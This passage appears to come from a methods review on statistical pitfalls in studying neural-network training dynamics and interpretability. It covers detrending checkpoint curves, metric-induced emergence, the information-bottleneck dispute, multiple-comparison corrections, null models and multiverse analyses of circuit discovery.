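Researchers can analyse changes between checkpoints instead of the values themselves, or detrend the values by fitting a trend over time and analysing what remains. The results can differ greatly. Granger and Newbold cite a study of the British economy in which two economic series appeared to explain 99% of the variation in consumption, but none of the variation in its yearly changes.

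Neither method fully solves the problem. When Granger and Newbold added random measurement noise to their random walks, tests on the changes still gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Checkpoint scores contain similar noise because each comes from a limited number of test items. Analysing changes or detrended values can also miss a real relationship that develops slowly. Granger and Newbold therefore suggest analysing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

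Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used several of these remedies in a study of fine-tuning, *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (They are not the Li and Fan of the OLMoE study.) They wanted to explain why accuracy on training data often keeps rising after accuracy on new data has levelled off, and proposed that the model increasingly relies on details specific to individual examples. To test this, they measured gradients, which show how the loss on an example would respond to a small change in each weight. They calculated how much the pattern of gradient sizes differed between examples, a quantity called gradient dispersion here.

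They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination, or 90 runs in total. Each run lasted ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Both gradient dispersion and the accuracy gap tended to grow over time, so we would expect them to correlate even if they were unrelated.

Li and colleagues calculated a separate correlation across the checkpoints of each run, then averaged the 90 results with equal weight. This kept differences between models and tasks from creating a correlation, and kept runs with more checkpoints from counting for more. They repeated the calculation after removing three shapes of trend, and again using changes over one epoch.

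| What they correlated | Average correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| Values after removing a straight-line trend | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| Values after removing a quadratic trend | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| Values after removing a logarithmic trend | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

The last four rows are much better evidence than the first. When the gap grew unusually fast during an epoch, gradient dispersion usually did too, which a steady drift can't explain. Removing curved trends reduced the correlation by almost half. Part of the original correlation may therefore have come from both curves rising quickly and then flattening, although removing the trends could also have removed some of a real relationship.

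They also smoothed both curves before correlating them, which raised the average correlation for the original values from 0.841 to 0.895. Smoothing reduces noise, but it also makes neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so a higher correlation between smoothed curves isn't stronger evidence of a relationship.

Another result in the same study shows why agreement between runs can't replace detrending. In 15 runs on artificial data, gradient dispersion had an average correlation of 0.830 with a loss-based version of the gap. The correlation was positive in every run, but all 15 runs shared the same drift. Removing a straight-line trend lowered the average to −0.145 and left only 6 of the 15 correlations positive.

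When several runs share a training schedule, researchers can also correlate one run's dispersion with another run's gap at the same steps. If these mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as pairs from the same run, the correlation reflects a trend that all the runs share. This check doesn't require assuming a shape for the trend. A relationship that passes could still have a common cause, which is why Li and colleagues also intervened on the gradients during training.

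### Which population the runs represent

Li and colleagues treated runs, not checkpoints, as independent observations. The correlation was positive in all 90 runs, from which they calculated, using a two-sided 95% interval, that the true share of positive runs is at least 96%. This bound is sound for the average rate across new fine-tuning runs with the same 18 combinations of model and task. But it applies to the correlation between the original values, including any part that comes from drift. With a logarithmic trend removed, the correlation is positive in 79 of the 90 runs, which gives an interval of roughly 79% to 94%.

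The 90 runs are also grouped, because all 30 runs of each language model started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The seed changed only the newly added parts and the order of the data. For a claim about new combinations of model and task, a rough calculation with 18 observations would reduce the lower bound to 81%. For a claim about other pretrained models, there would be only three observations, and the lower bound would be 29%.

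The correlation of 0.977 in Howe's forecasting study doesn't have the problems of drifting curves, because Howe calculated it across runs. The sample size was therefore 30, however many checkpoints each run had.

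## How the choice of metric creates or hides a transition

Even with enough independent runs, a study can report a transition that comes from its metric, or miss one that its metric smooths away. Suppose a model has to write a 20-token answer and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is p²⁰.

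| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

The first half of the improvement in per-token accuracy raises exact match only to 11%, and the second half adds 71 points. Widely spaced measurements make the rise look even more sudden, as *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out. A researcher who tested only the first and last models in the table would see exact match jump from 1% to 82%. In practice, errors often cluster in the same answers, so exact match rises less steeply than in the table.

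Exact match can also hide a real jump. If per-token accuracy jumped from 0.3 to 0.6 between two checkpoints, exact match would stay below 0.01%. Average loss can hide jumps in individual skills too. Baherwani and colleagues support an earlier theory that models learn individual skills abruptly but at different times, so the total loss falls smoothly.

### The argument over emergent abilities

These effects were central to a dispute about abilities that seemed absent from smaller language models and suddenly present in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric. Accuracy on a question is discontinuous because the score is either 0 or 1. When they used continuous metrics, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

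They allowed that some discontinuities could be genuine and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes. Their argument was about model size, but it applies equally to a curve plotted over training steps.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on intermediate checkpoints, using two multiple-choice exams. It compared accuracy with two continuous metrics: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three metrics began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

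This is good evidence that the tipping point doesn't depend on scoring answers as right or wrong. It is weaker evidence that the change happened over few training steps, because the comparison was with loss, not steps. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a change spread over many late steps can fit into a narrow range of loss.

A continuous metric can also make a steady change look abrupt. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so researchers often convert them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no limits. If the log-odds rise steadily from −8 to 8 during a run, the probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 27% of the run.

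That effect is too weak to explain the jumps in correct-token probability that Baherwani and colleagues found between neighbouring checkpoints. For example, a jump from 5% to 50% raises the log-odds by 2.9. If that happened within 1,000 of a run's 143,000 steps, a steady rise at the same rate would raise the log-odds by more than 400 over the whole run.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a continuous metric that would match exact match as closely as possible. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, and then averaged over all answers:

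error = (1/N) × Σ (highest loss on any token of the answer)

N is the number of answers. This worst-token error is suitable because one wrong token makes an answer fail exact match, while an ordinary average would dilute one bad token among many good ones. The error varies continuously with the token losses, but the addition models that differed only in seed still formed two groups. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out and the split was less clear.

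Zhao and colleagues identified these splits from plots. They ran a formal test, Hartigan's dip test, only on the loss for exam answers and for the task of turning statements into questions. The test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. A large gap is evidence of more than one group.

A metric can make one group of runs look like two. Suppose the log-odds of success across runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. About a third of the runs would then have a success probability below 10%, and another third above 90%. Loss doesn't compress the failed runs into a narrow range in this way, so a split in loss is stronger evidence of two groups.

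In the exam experiment, models that all had close to zero accuracy fell into separate clusters by loss, so accuracy hid the groups. This evidence from Zhao and colleagues contradicts the view that continuous metrics always remove a split. But it concerns finished models, so it doesn't show how quickly any one of them learned during training.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

A claim about phases of training changed substantially when other researchers measured the same kind of network differently. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer to a 12-bit input. They tracked mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. There were 4,096 equally likely inputs, so a layer's activity could carry at most 12 bits about the input.

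They reported two phases of training. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the correct answer. In the much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input. This agreed with the information-bottleneck theory, in which a good network keeps the information it needs to predict the answer and discards the rest.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks, a large sample for this field, with different initial weights and training examples. The networks followed very similar paths. They wrote that compression seemed to be a general property of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, but that others should check this on larger problems. They attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches and thought it could explain why networks generalise.

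Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first reproduced the result with the original code. They then switched the activation function, the rule that converts a unit's input into its output, from tanh to ReLU. Tanh squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU, a more common choice, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input only rose, so there was no compression phase.

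Compression also appeared when networks were trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness of small batches. It was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. These results count against the claims that small-batch randomness causes compression and that compression helps networks generalise.

#### What the bins measured

The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported came largely from binning. To calculate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in a bin as identical. The top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so it includes the tanh outputs for inputs of both 2 (0.964) and 5 (0.9999). As the weights grow during training, more outputs move into the two end bins, and the measured information falls.

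Saxe and colleagues demonstrated this with a single hidden unit. As its weight increased, the measured information first rose and then fell towards 1 bit, compared with a maximum of 4.9 bits for 30 bins. With ReLU, the measured information kept rising.

The network itself doesn't use bins. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that a tanh network without added noise gives different inputs at least slightly different activity. The true mutual information therefore stays at its maximum (12 bits here) throughout training for a finite set of inputs and is infinite for continuous inputs, so it can't go through phases in either case.

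Goldfeld and Polyanskiy nevertheless argue that the binned figure reflected a real change. During training, a network gathers inputs with the same label into tighter clusters, and points in a tight cluster often share a bin. They describe experiments on networks with built-in noise, where mutual information does vary, and it fell as clusters formed. On this account, the original study had detected clustering but misidentified it as a loss of information.

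#### Better bins and exact calculation

While the paper by Saxe and colleagues was still under review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied publicly that the group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. They also presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimation methods and still found no compression.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a problem with the bins that Saxe and colleagues had used on the other side of the dispute. Those bins covered a single range for a whole ReLU network, based on its highest activity at any time in training. But the highest activity can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so all of one layer's activity may fall into the lowest bin. When Chelombiev and colleagues adjusted the bins to each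 layer and epoch, they found compression in some ReLU networks.

Among networks that differed only in their initial weights, some compressed, some only fitted, and some did neither. In the average of 50 networks, the opposing changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a nearly flat curve that hid the phases in individual runs. Only compression in the last layer correlated with accuracy.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, calculated the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. They trained quantised networks, in which each unit could take at most 256 values in an epoch. The table shows their results on the original task, averaged over 50 repetitions.

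| Activation function in hidden layers | Output layer | Last hidden layer | Earlier hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Fitting and compression | Fitting and compression | Almost constant |
| ReLU | Fitting and compression | Fitting only | Fitting only |

These results confirm Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that compression can occur without any measurement error, but also Saxe and colleagues' claim that it isn't a general property of hidden layers.

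Lorenzen and colleagues also reproduced both earlier results in ordinary networks by using each side's bins. When they applied the original 30 bins to a ReLU network, the estimated information about the answer increased from one layer to a later one. This is impossible because a layer can only pass on information it has received, so the estimate had failed.

Even with exact calculation, Lorenzen and colleagues had to make an arbitrary choice about how many values each unit could take. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, almost no information was lost between layers. In larger networks trained on handwritten digits, information stayed near the maximum even when the networks were quantised. The researchers had hoped to resolve the controversy and acknowledged that they had not.

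Later work has not restored the general claim. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, review mixed findings, including a report of both phases in a large image classifier, and note that results depend heavily on the estimator. They instead measured how accurately a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They compared each trained layer with one that had random weights, to separate the effects of training from those of the layer's design.

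Changing the activation function and the bins exposed the original problem. More seeds would not have, because every additional tanh network would have been measured with the same 30 bins.

### How a transition gets its date

Researchers can observe a model only at its saved checkpoints, so they can date the appearance of an ability only to the interval between the last checkpoint without it and the first with it. Pythia's checkpoints double in step number up to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps, so the precision of the midpoint method that Baherwani and colleagues used depends on when the ability appears.

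| Last checkpoint without the ability | First checkpoint with it | Midpoint | Largest possible error | Error relative to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 384 | 128 steps | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 steps | 33% |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,500 | 500 steps | 0.5% |

Wide spacing between measurements also limits what a researcher can say about how fast a change happened. A jump between steps 100,000 and 101,000 might have taken ten steps or the full thousand.

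Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to save time. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method assumes that a model never loses an ability it has gained, because otherwise the search could land on any one of several crossings. The team checked this assumption and found that it held.

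#### Logarithmic axes and smoothing

Many papers plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. This makes early changes look slower and late changes look faster. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, a change from step 70,000 to step 140,000 fills about 6% of the width, although it takes 49% of the run. The slow generalisation that Power and colleagues observed between 100,000 and a million steps would fill one-sixth of a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, but nine-tenths of a linear one.

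Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used logarithmic axes to locate a related change in training. Early on, the average gradient was much larger than its random variation between batches, and later it was much smaller. They treated about 350 epochs as the boundary between fitting and compression. But two curves can cross at an exact epoch even if both are changing slowly, so a precise crossing point isn't evidence of a sudden change. Saxe and colleagues also found the same change in gradients in networks that didn't compress.

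Smoothing can make a sudden transition look gradual. If a researcher replaces each score with the average over a five-checkpoint window centred on it, an instant jump becomes a ramp that begins too early. Averaging only the current and earlier checkpoints avoids the early start but makes the jump look late. Averaging across runs that learn at different steps also blurs jumps, unless the researcher first aligns the runs at their transitions.

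#### The threshold for success

The date of a transition also depends on the score that counts as success. Suppose the per-token accuracy of the model in the first example rises from 0.80 to 0.99 at a constant rate over 100,000 steps. Its exact-match score passes 10% at about step 48,000, 50% at step 87,000 and 80% at step 99,000. The choice among these thresholds could therefore move the reported date by more than 50,000 steps in the same run.

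The top-guess criterion that Baherwani and colleagues used is sensible for a model that always gives its top guess, but the result also depends on the probabilities of the competing tokens. A correct token with a probability of 10% can rank first if the remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of others, while one with 45% can rank second if a single other token is more probable.

Noise tends to make the first crossing too early. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 45% for five checkpoints, and a researcher tests each one on 100 new questions. The chance of scoring at least 50% is about 18% at each checkpoint and about 63% at at least one of them. Requiring success at several consecutive checkpoints reduces this bias if the researcher chooses the rule before seeing the curve.

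### Checking whether a change is sudden

The most useful check is to plot a continuous metric beside the thresholded one at the same checkpoints. The continuous metric could be per-token accuracy or the worst-token error for a long answer, or the log-odds of the correct answer for a single token. If only the thresholded curve jumps, the paper can still report when the model became able to complete the task, which may matter to users, but it shouldn't describe the jump as a sudden change inside the model.

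Dating the transition with several thresholds also helps show how sudden it is. If the change is sudden, thresholds of 10%, 50% and 80% give almost the same date. If the dates are far apart, as in the exact-match example, the paper should report the whole range. Zhao and colleagues defined a successful run as one scoring above 20% on addition and above 50% on counting. The choice of threshold makes little difference when few runs have intermediate scores, which readers can check from a histogram.

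A paper should report the date of each transition with an interval. For one run, the interval should cover at least the gap between the checkpoints just before and after the transition, and it should be wider if the test has few questions. If the paper makes a claim about a training recipe, it should also report the spread of dates across runs.

Researchers can also test how sudden a curve is. Zhao and colleagues used two scores from earlier work on model size, called linearity and breakthroughness, which also work for checkpoints. Both divide the total change by a typical change between neighbouring points:

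linearity = total change / √(mean of squared changes)

breakthroughness = total change / √(median of squared changes)

A single large jump raises the mean of the squared changes but hardly affects the median, so a sudden curve has low linearity and high breakthroughness. The table gives both scores for three curves, each measured at 11 evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Curve | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
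|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy rising steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| Exact match on 20 tokens for the same model | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Score rising by 0.01 nine times and by 0.91 once | 3.5 | 100 |

The exact-match curve is steeper at the end than the per-token accuracy curve, but it is far closer to a steady rise than to a real jump.

No single value of breakthroughness separates sudden from gradual curves, because the score depends on checkpoint spacing and evaluation noise. A researcher can set a threshold for a run by fitting a gradual curve to the continuous metric, simulating many copies with the amount of noise expected from the evaluation, and calculating breakthroughness for each. If hardly any of the simulated curves score as high as the real one, gradual change is a poor explanation for that run. The researcher should repeat this check for each run and report how many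 runs score above their threshold.

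## Many comparisons and many defensible analyses

Even with a sound metric and several runs, researchers can find a pattern that isn't there if they look in enough places. Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, or 384 heads, and each run has 154 checkpoints. A researcher looking for heads that respond differently to true and false statements might test every head at every checkpoint, which makes 59,136 tests. Even if no head does, about 5% of the tests, or 2,957, will give a p-value below 0.05.

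Few researchers run all these tests formally. But someone who looks through plots of 384 heads and writes up the most striking one has done the same kind of search, and readers will see only one result.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 59,136 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0000008, which keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%. However, real effects of moderate size will usually not meet this threshold.

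Holm's version is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) applies it to twelve comparisons of how well models' internal activity matches recordings of human brains. On one set of recordings, models trained on simple stories scored 0.057 higher than networks with random weights (p = 0.018) and 0.053 higher than models trained on code (p = 0.00000002). After the correction, the first p-value rose to 0.145, and only the second result was significant. The two differences are almost the same size and involve the same story-trained models, but the first is less certain because the study estimated the average for random networks much less precisely.

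A different approach is to tolerate some false positives but limit their share. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false positives among all the results that a researcher declares significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

Here p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, m is the number of tests and q is the target rate. The researcher accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and five above 0.2. With Bonferroni, the researcher accepts only the first two, which are below 0.005. With Benjamini–Hochberg and a 5% target, the researcher accepts the first five, because 0.024 is below 5/10 × 0.05.

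*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses this procedure and notes that it suits exploratory work. If the procedure selects 2,000 combinations of head and checkpoint, about 100 of them may be false positives. That is acceptable in a list of candidates, but being on the list isn't enough evidence to justify a paper about one head.

#### Why dependence between tests matters

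Because of autocorrelation, tests on neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent. The expected number of false positives is still 2,957, but they cluster. In the extreme case, where each head gives the same result at every checkpoint, about 19 heads would look significant throughout the run. With weaker dependence, a head might be significant only from step 40,000 to step 70,000. A researcher could easily mistake this for a structure that forms and later fades.

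The Bonferroni guarantee holds under any dependence, but the correction is too strict when many tests nearly repeat one another. In the extreme case, where the repeats are exact and only 384 tests are distinct, a threshold of 0.00013 would be enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A version valid under any dependence divides the target rate by about 11.6 for the full number of tests.

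Researchers can avoid much of the problem by running fewer tests. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* averages each model's score over all its layers for the main comparisons. *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026) divides training into intervals, treats each seed as an experimental subject, and compares loss between intervals with a Bonferroni correction. This design needs few tests and counts runs as the replicates, but its main null hypothesis is too easy to reject because nobody expects loss to stay the same throughout training.

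### Searching in some runs and confirming in others

PolyPythias includes ten runs of the 410M model, so a researcher could measure each head's response to true and false statements in every run. For each head, a sign test would count the runs in which the response to true statements was stronger. If all ten runs agree, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, which is the smallest value the test can give with ten runs. It is still more than 2,000 times the Bonferroni threshold. Reaching that threshold would take 22 runs in complete agreement.

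Even if no head responds to truth, about 116 of the 59,136 combinations will agree in all ten runs by chance. An effect that appears in all ten seeds is therefore weak evidence if the researcher found the head by searching those same seeds. A t-test could give much smaller p-values, but it assumes a normal distribution, and ten runs are too few to check that assumption so far into the tails.

A better design is to search freely in some runs and then test one stated hypothesis in the others. With five runs for each purpose, the researcher can look at everything in the first five and write down one head, one measure, one checkpoint and one direction of effect. If all five remaining runs agree with the prediction, the one-sided p-value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. Other checkpoints from the first five runs can't confirm the hypothesis, because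 they share whatever was peculiar to those runs.

Five confirmation runs are enough only for a very consistent effect. If 80% of seeds show the effect, all five runs will show it about a third of the time.

#### Finding the same head in another run

The hypothesis can't specify a head by its position, because different heads may do the same job in different seeds. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well heads correspond between runs. They trained 50 copies of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and 5 copies of each configuration of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They gave every copy the same prompts and compared attention patterns to match each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy.

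In one eight-layer model, heads matched across runs had an average similarity of 1.0 (identical patterns) in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were the least stable, and longer prompts lowered the similarity further. Choosing the best match from several candidates also produces a higher similarity than fixing the match in advance would. Some heads in the middle layers may therefore have no real counterpart in another run.

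A hypothesis should instead identify a head by what it does, such as "the head that copies most strongly from earlier text". In each confirmation run, the researcher finds that head with one set of prompts and tests the prediction with another. Using the same prompts for both would reintroduce a smaller selection bias, because a head can score highest partly by chance.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give an example of confirmation with new models. They built a language model of 6.9 million parameters from modules that can exchange messages only through a shared channel. They tested whether the module that answers a question combines the message it receives with facts in its own memory or just passes on an answer another module worked out. To do this, they replaced the message with one from a different input, chosen so that the two possibilities would produce different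 answers.

With the swap, four models gave the answer predicted by combining the facts in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. He and Wu had fixed the place of the swap, the test questions and the metrics before they evaluated these models. They then wrote a plan, trained four more models under it with a quarter as many sets of training examples, and reached the same conclusions. With four successes in four runs, the lower bound on how often new seeds would agree is only 47%. But the effect within each model is far too large to have come from searching through many possible tests.

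### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods that were common at the time. They tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

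*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon test with a neural network. Researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. Many measurements of the network's internal activity still correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of a model's internal activity, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

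A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations but not the probe's success. Even without training, a random network turns different words into different patterns of activity. These patterns carry information from the words, so a probe can learn which ones go with positive reviews.

#### Testing against networks that learned nothing

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained model with null models, which are comparison systems known to lack the claimed structure. The researcher applies the same method to the trained model and to B null models, and calculates

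p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 null models the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and with 20 it is just under 0.05. The paper applies the test to three kinds of information:

| Information | Null model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | All weights random | Every layer beats guessing, but no layer is distinguishable from the null models |
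| Parts of speech, in BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers beat the null models |
| Location of named places, in Pythia-160M | Trained word embeddings, all later layers random | The final layers beat the null models |

The sentiment result shows that beating random guessing is the wrong standard for a claim about learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and a larger test might detect it.

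The choice of null model determines what the test measures. In the experiment on places, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the word embeddings alone, so keeping the embeddings and randomising everything after them isolates what the later layers contribute. A partly trained checkpoint could be the null model for a claim about what later training adds.

Null models with random weights take little compute because they need no training. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 of them, which is practical on ordinary hardware. However, the test involves only one trained model, so a small p-value is no evidence about other seeds.

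#### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that need different remedies. The last column gives an example of each failure from the study of training.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, data or settings, or the researcher made many comparisons without correction | A head stands out in one run only |
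| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A researcher divides a gradual change into five stages |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different sets of heads each reproduce a skill |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can detect sentiment, so the researcher claims that the model uses it |

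More runs and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and null models help with mismatched claims. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem because more data of the same kind can't solve it.

It gives a minimal example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that includes only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only B. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. The researcher can show that either one is incomplete only by intervening. For example, forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which the explanation with only B fails to predict.

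#### Synthetic rivals for individual features

Some methods search through far more candidates than there are attention heads. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable concepts. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, searched the 512 most active of 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M for those related to sentiment, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

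For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, a synthetic variable with the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to sentiment. A feature counted as a discovery only if it was sufficiently more useful than its knockoff for predicting sentiment. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, this left 129 features, of which on average no more than about 13 should be false discoveries.

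The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated their distribution with a bell curve, which fits poorly because the features are designed to be zero most of the time. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious, but a feature can fail to beat its knockoff because its real effect is small. The study covers one model and one random seed, so it can't show whether another training run would produce similar features.

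### When defensible choices give different answers

Researchers can reach different conclusions without making any mistake, because competent people differ on how to analyze data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how much one such choice can matter in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each of several public models (410 million to 13 billion parameters) on 91 simple tasks, and ranked the tasks by when each model learned them.

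When they dated each task by the first checkpoint at which a model exceeded a fixed accuracy, the order of tasks was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The agreement dropped substantially when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score instead. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still being bad at the task.

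That is a good reason, but the fixed threshold raises agreement in another way. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned in joint last place, so if two models fail at the same hard tasks, their orders will partly match even if they learned the easier tasks in different orders.

#### A multiverse of circuits

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every defensible combination of choices and reports the spread of answers. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this method, which comes from psychology, to circuit discovery. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Mahale asked whether a second analyst would find a compatible circuit. If not, a circuit would not help the makers of high-risk AI systems document how those systems work, as European law requires.

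Mahale studied how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient in a sentence that names two people. He or she varied seven analysis choices, including how to score connections, how to switch them off and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications.

For 8,279 of these specifications, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. Two of these 7,561 specifications chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers.

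Agreeing on one choice would help only a little:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs of specifications that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 59.4% |
| Way of switching connections off | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold for including connections | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
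| Random seed | 73.1% |

The seed determined only which prompts were sampled, so its small effect is not evidence about how much training runs vary. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so.

Much of the disagreement concerns circuit size. Mahale's circuits range from 10 to 10,000 connections, and analysts who keep such different numbers will describe the result differently. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers mattered most.

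That figure is an average across circuit sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same claim, but at each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed when the claim included the size category. These higher rates are more relevant because people usually want a small circuit.

The excluded specifications also affect the results. One metric almost always produced a circuit, while another failed 78% of the time. The first metric therefore accounted for 52% of the claims, although only a quarter of the specifications used it. It also accounted for more than three-quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4% figure, so that figure mostly reflects this one metric.

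Pooling circuits of different sizes can reverse a comparison. Among circuits of equal size, those found by discovery methods disagreed less often than random ones (27.5% against 42.3%), so the methods do better than chance. Over all sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed more often (73.2% against 67.7%), because large random circuits touch every component and always give the same claim.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

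Disagreement between circuits would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They studied a copying task in which a random sequence of words begins to repeat and the model has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits, treating rare and common words separately and drawing three fresh samples of words for each frequency group.

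Two circuits for the same frequency group overlapped slightly more than two for different groups, so the circuits looked specialised. Makou and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within groups and 0.366 between them.

They then took the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one group and added them to the core shared by all groups. If these connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from their own group. But the improvement for other groups was 81% to 97% as large, depending on the model. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that did use different components, and their method detected the difference.

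Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse analysis do not behave alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, barely better than chance. Knowing which examples one circuit got right gave almost no help in predicting which ones another got right, even though the two might be right equally often.

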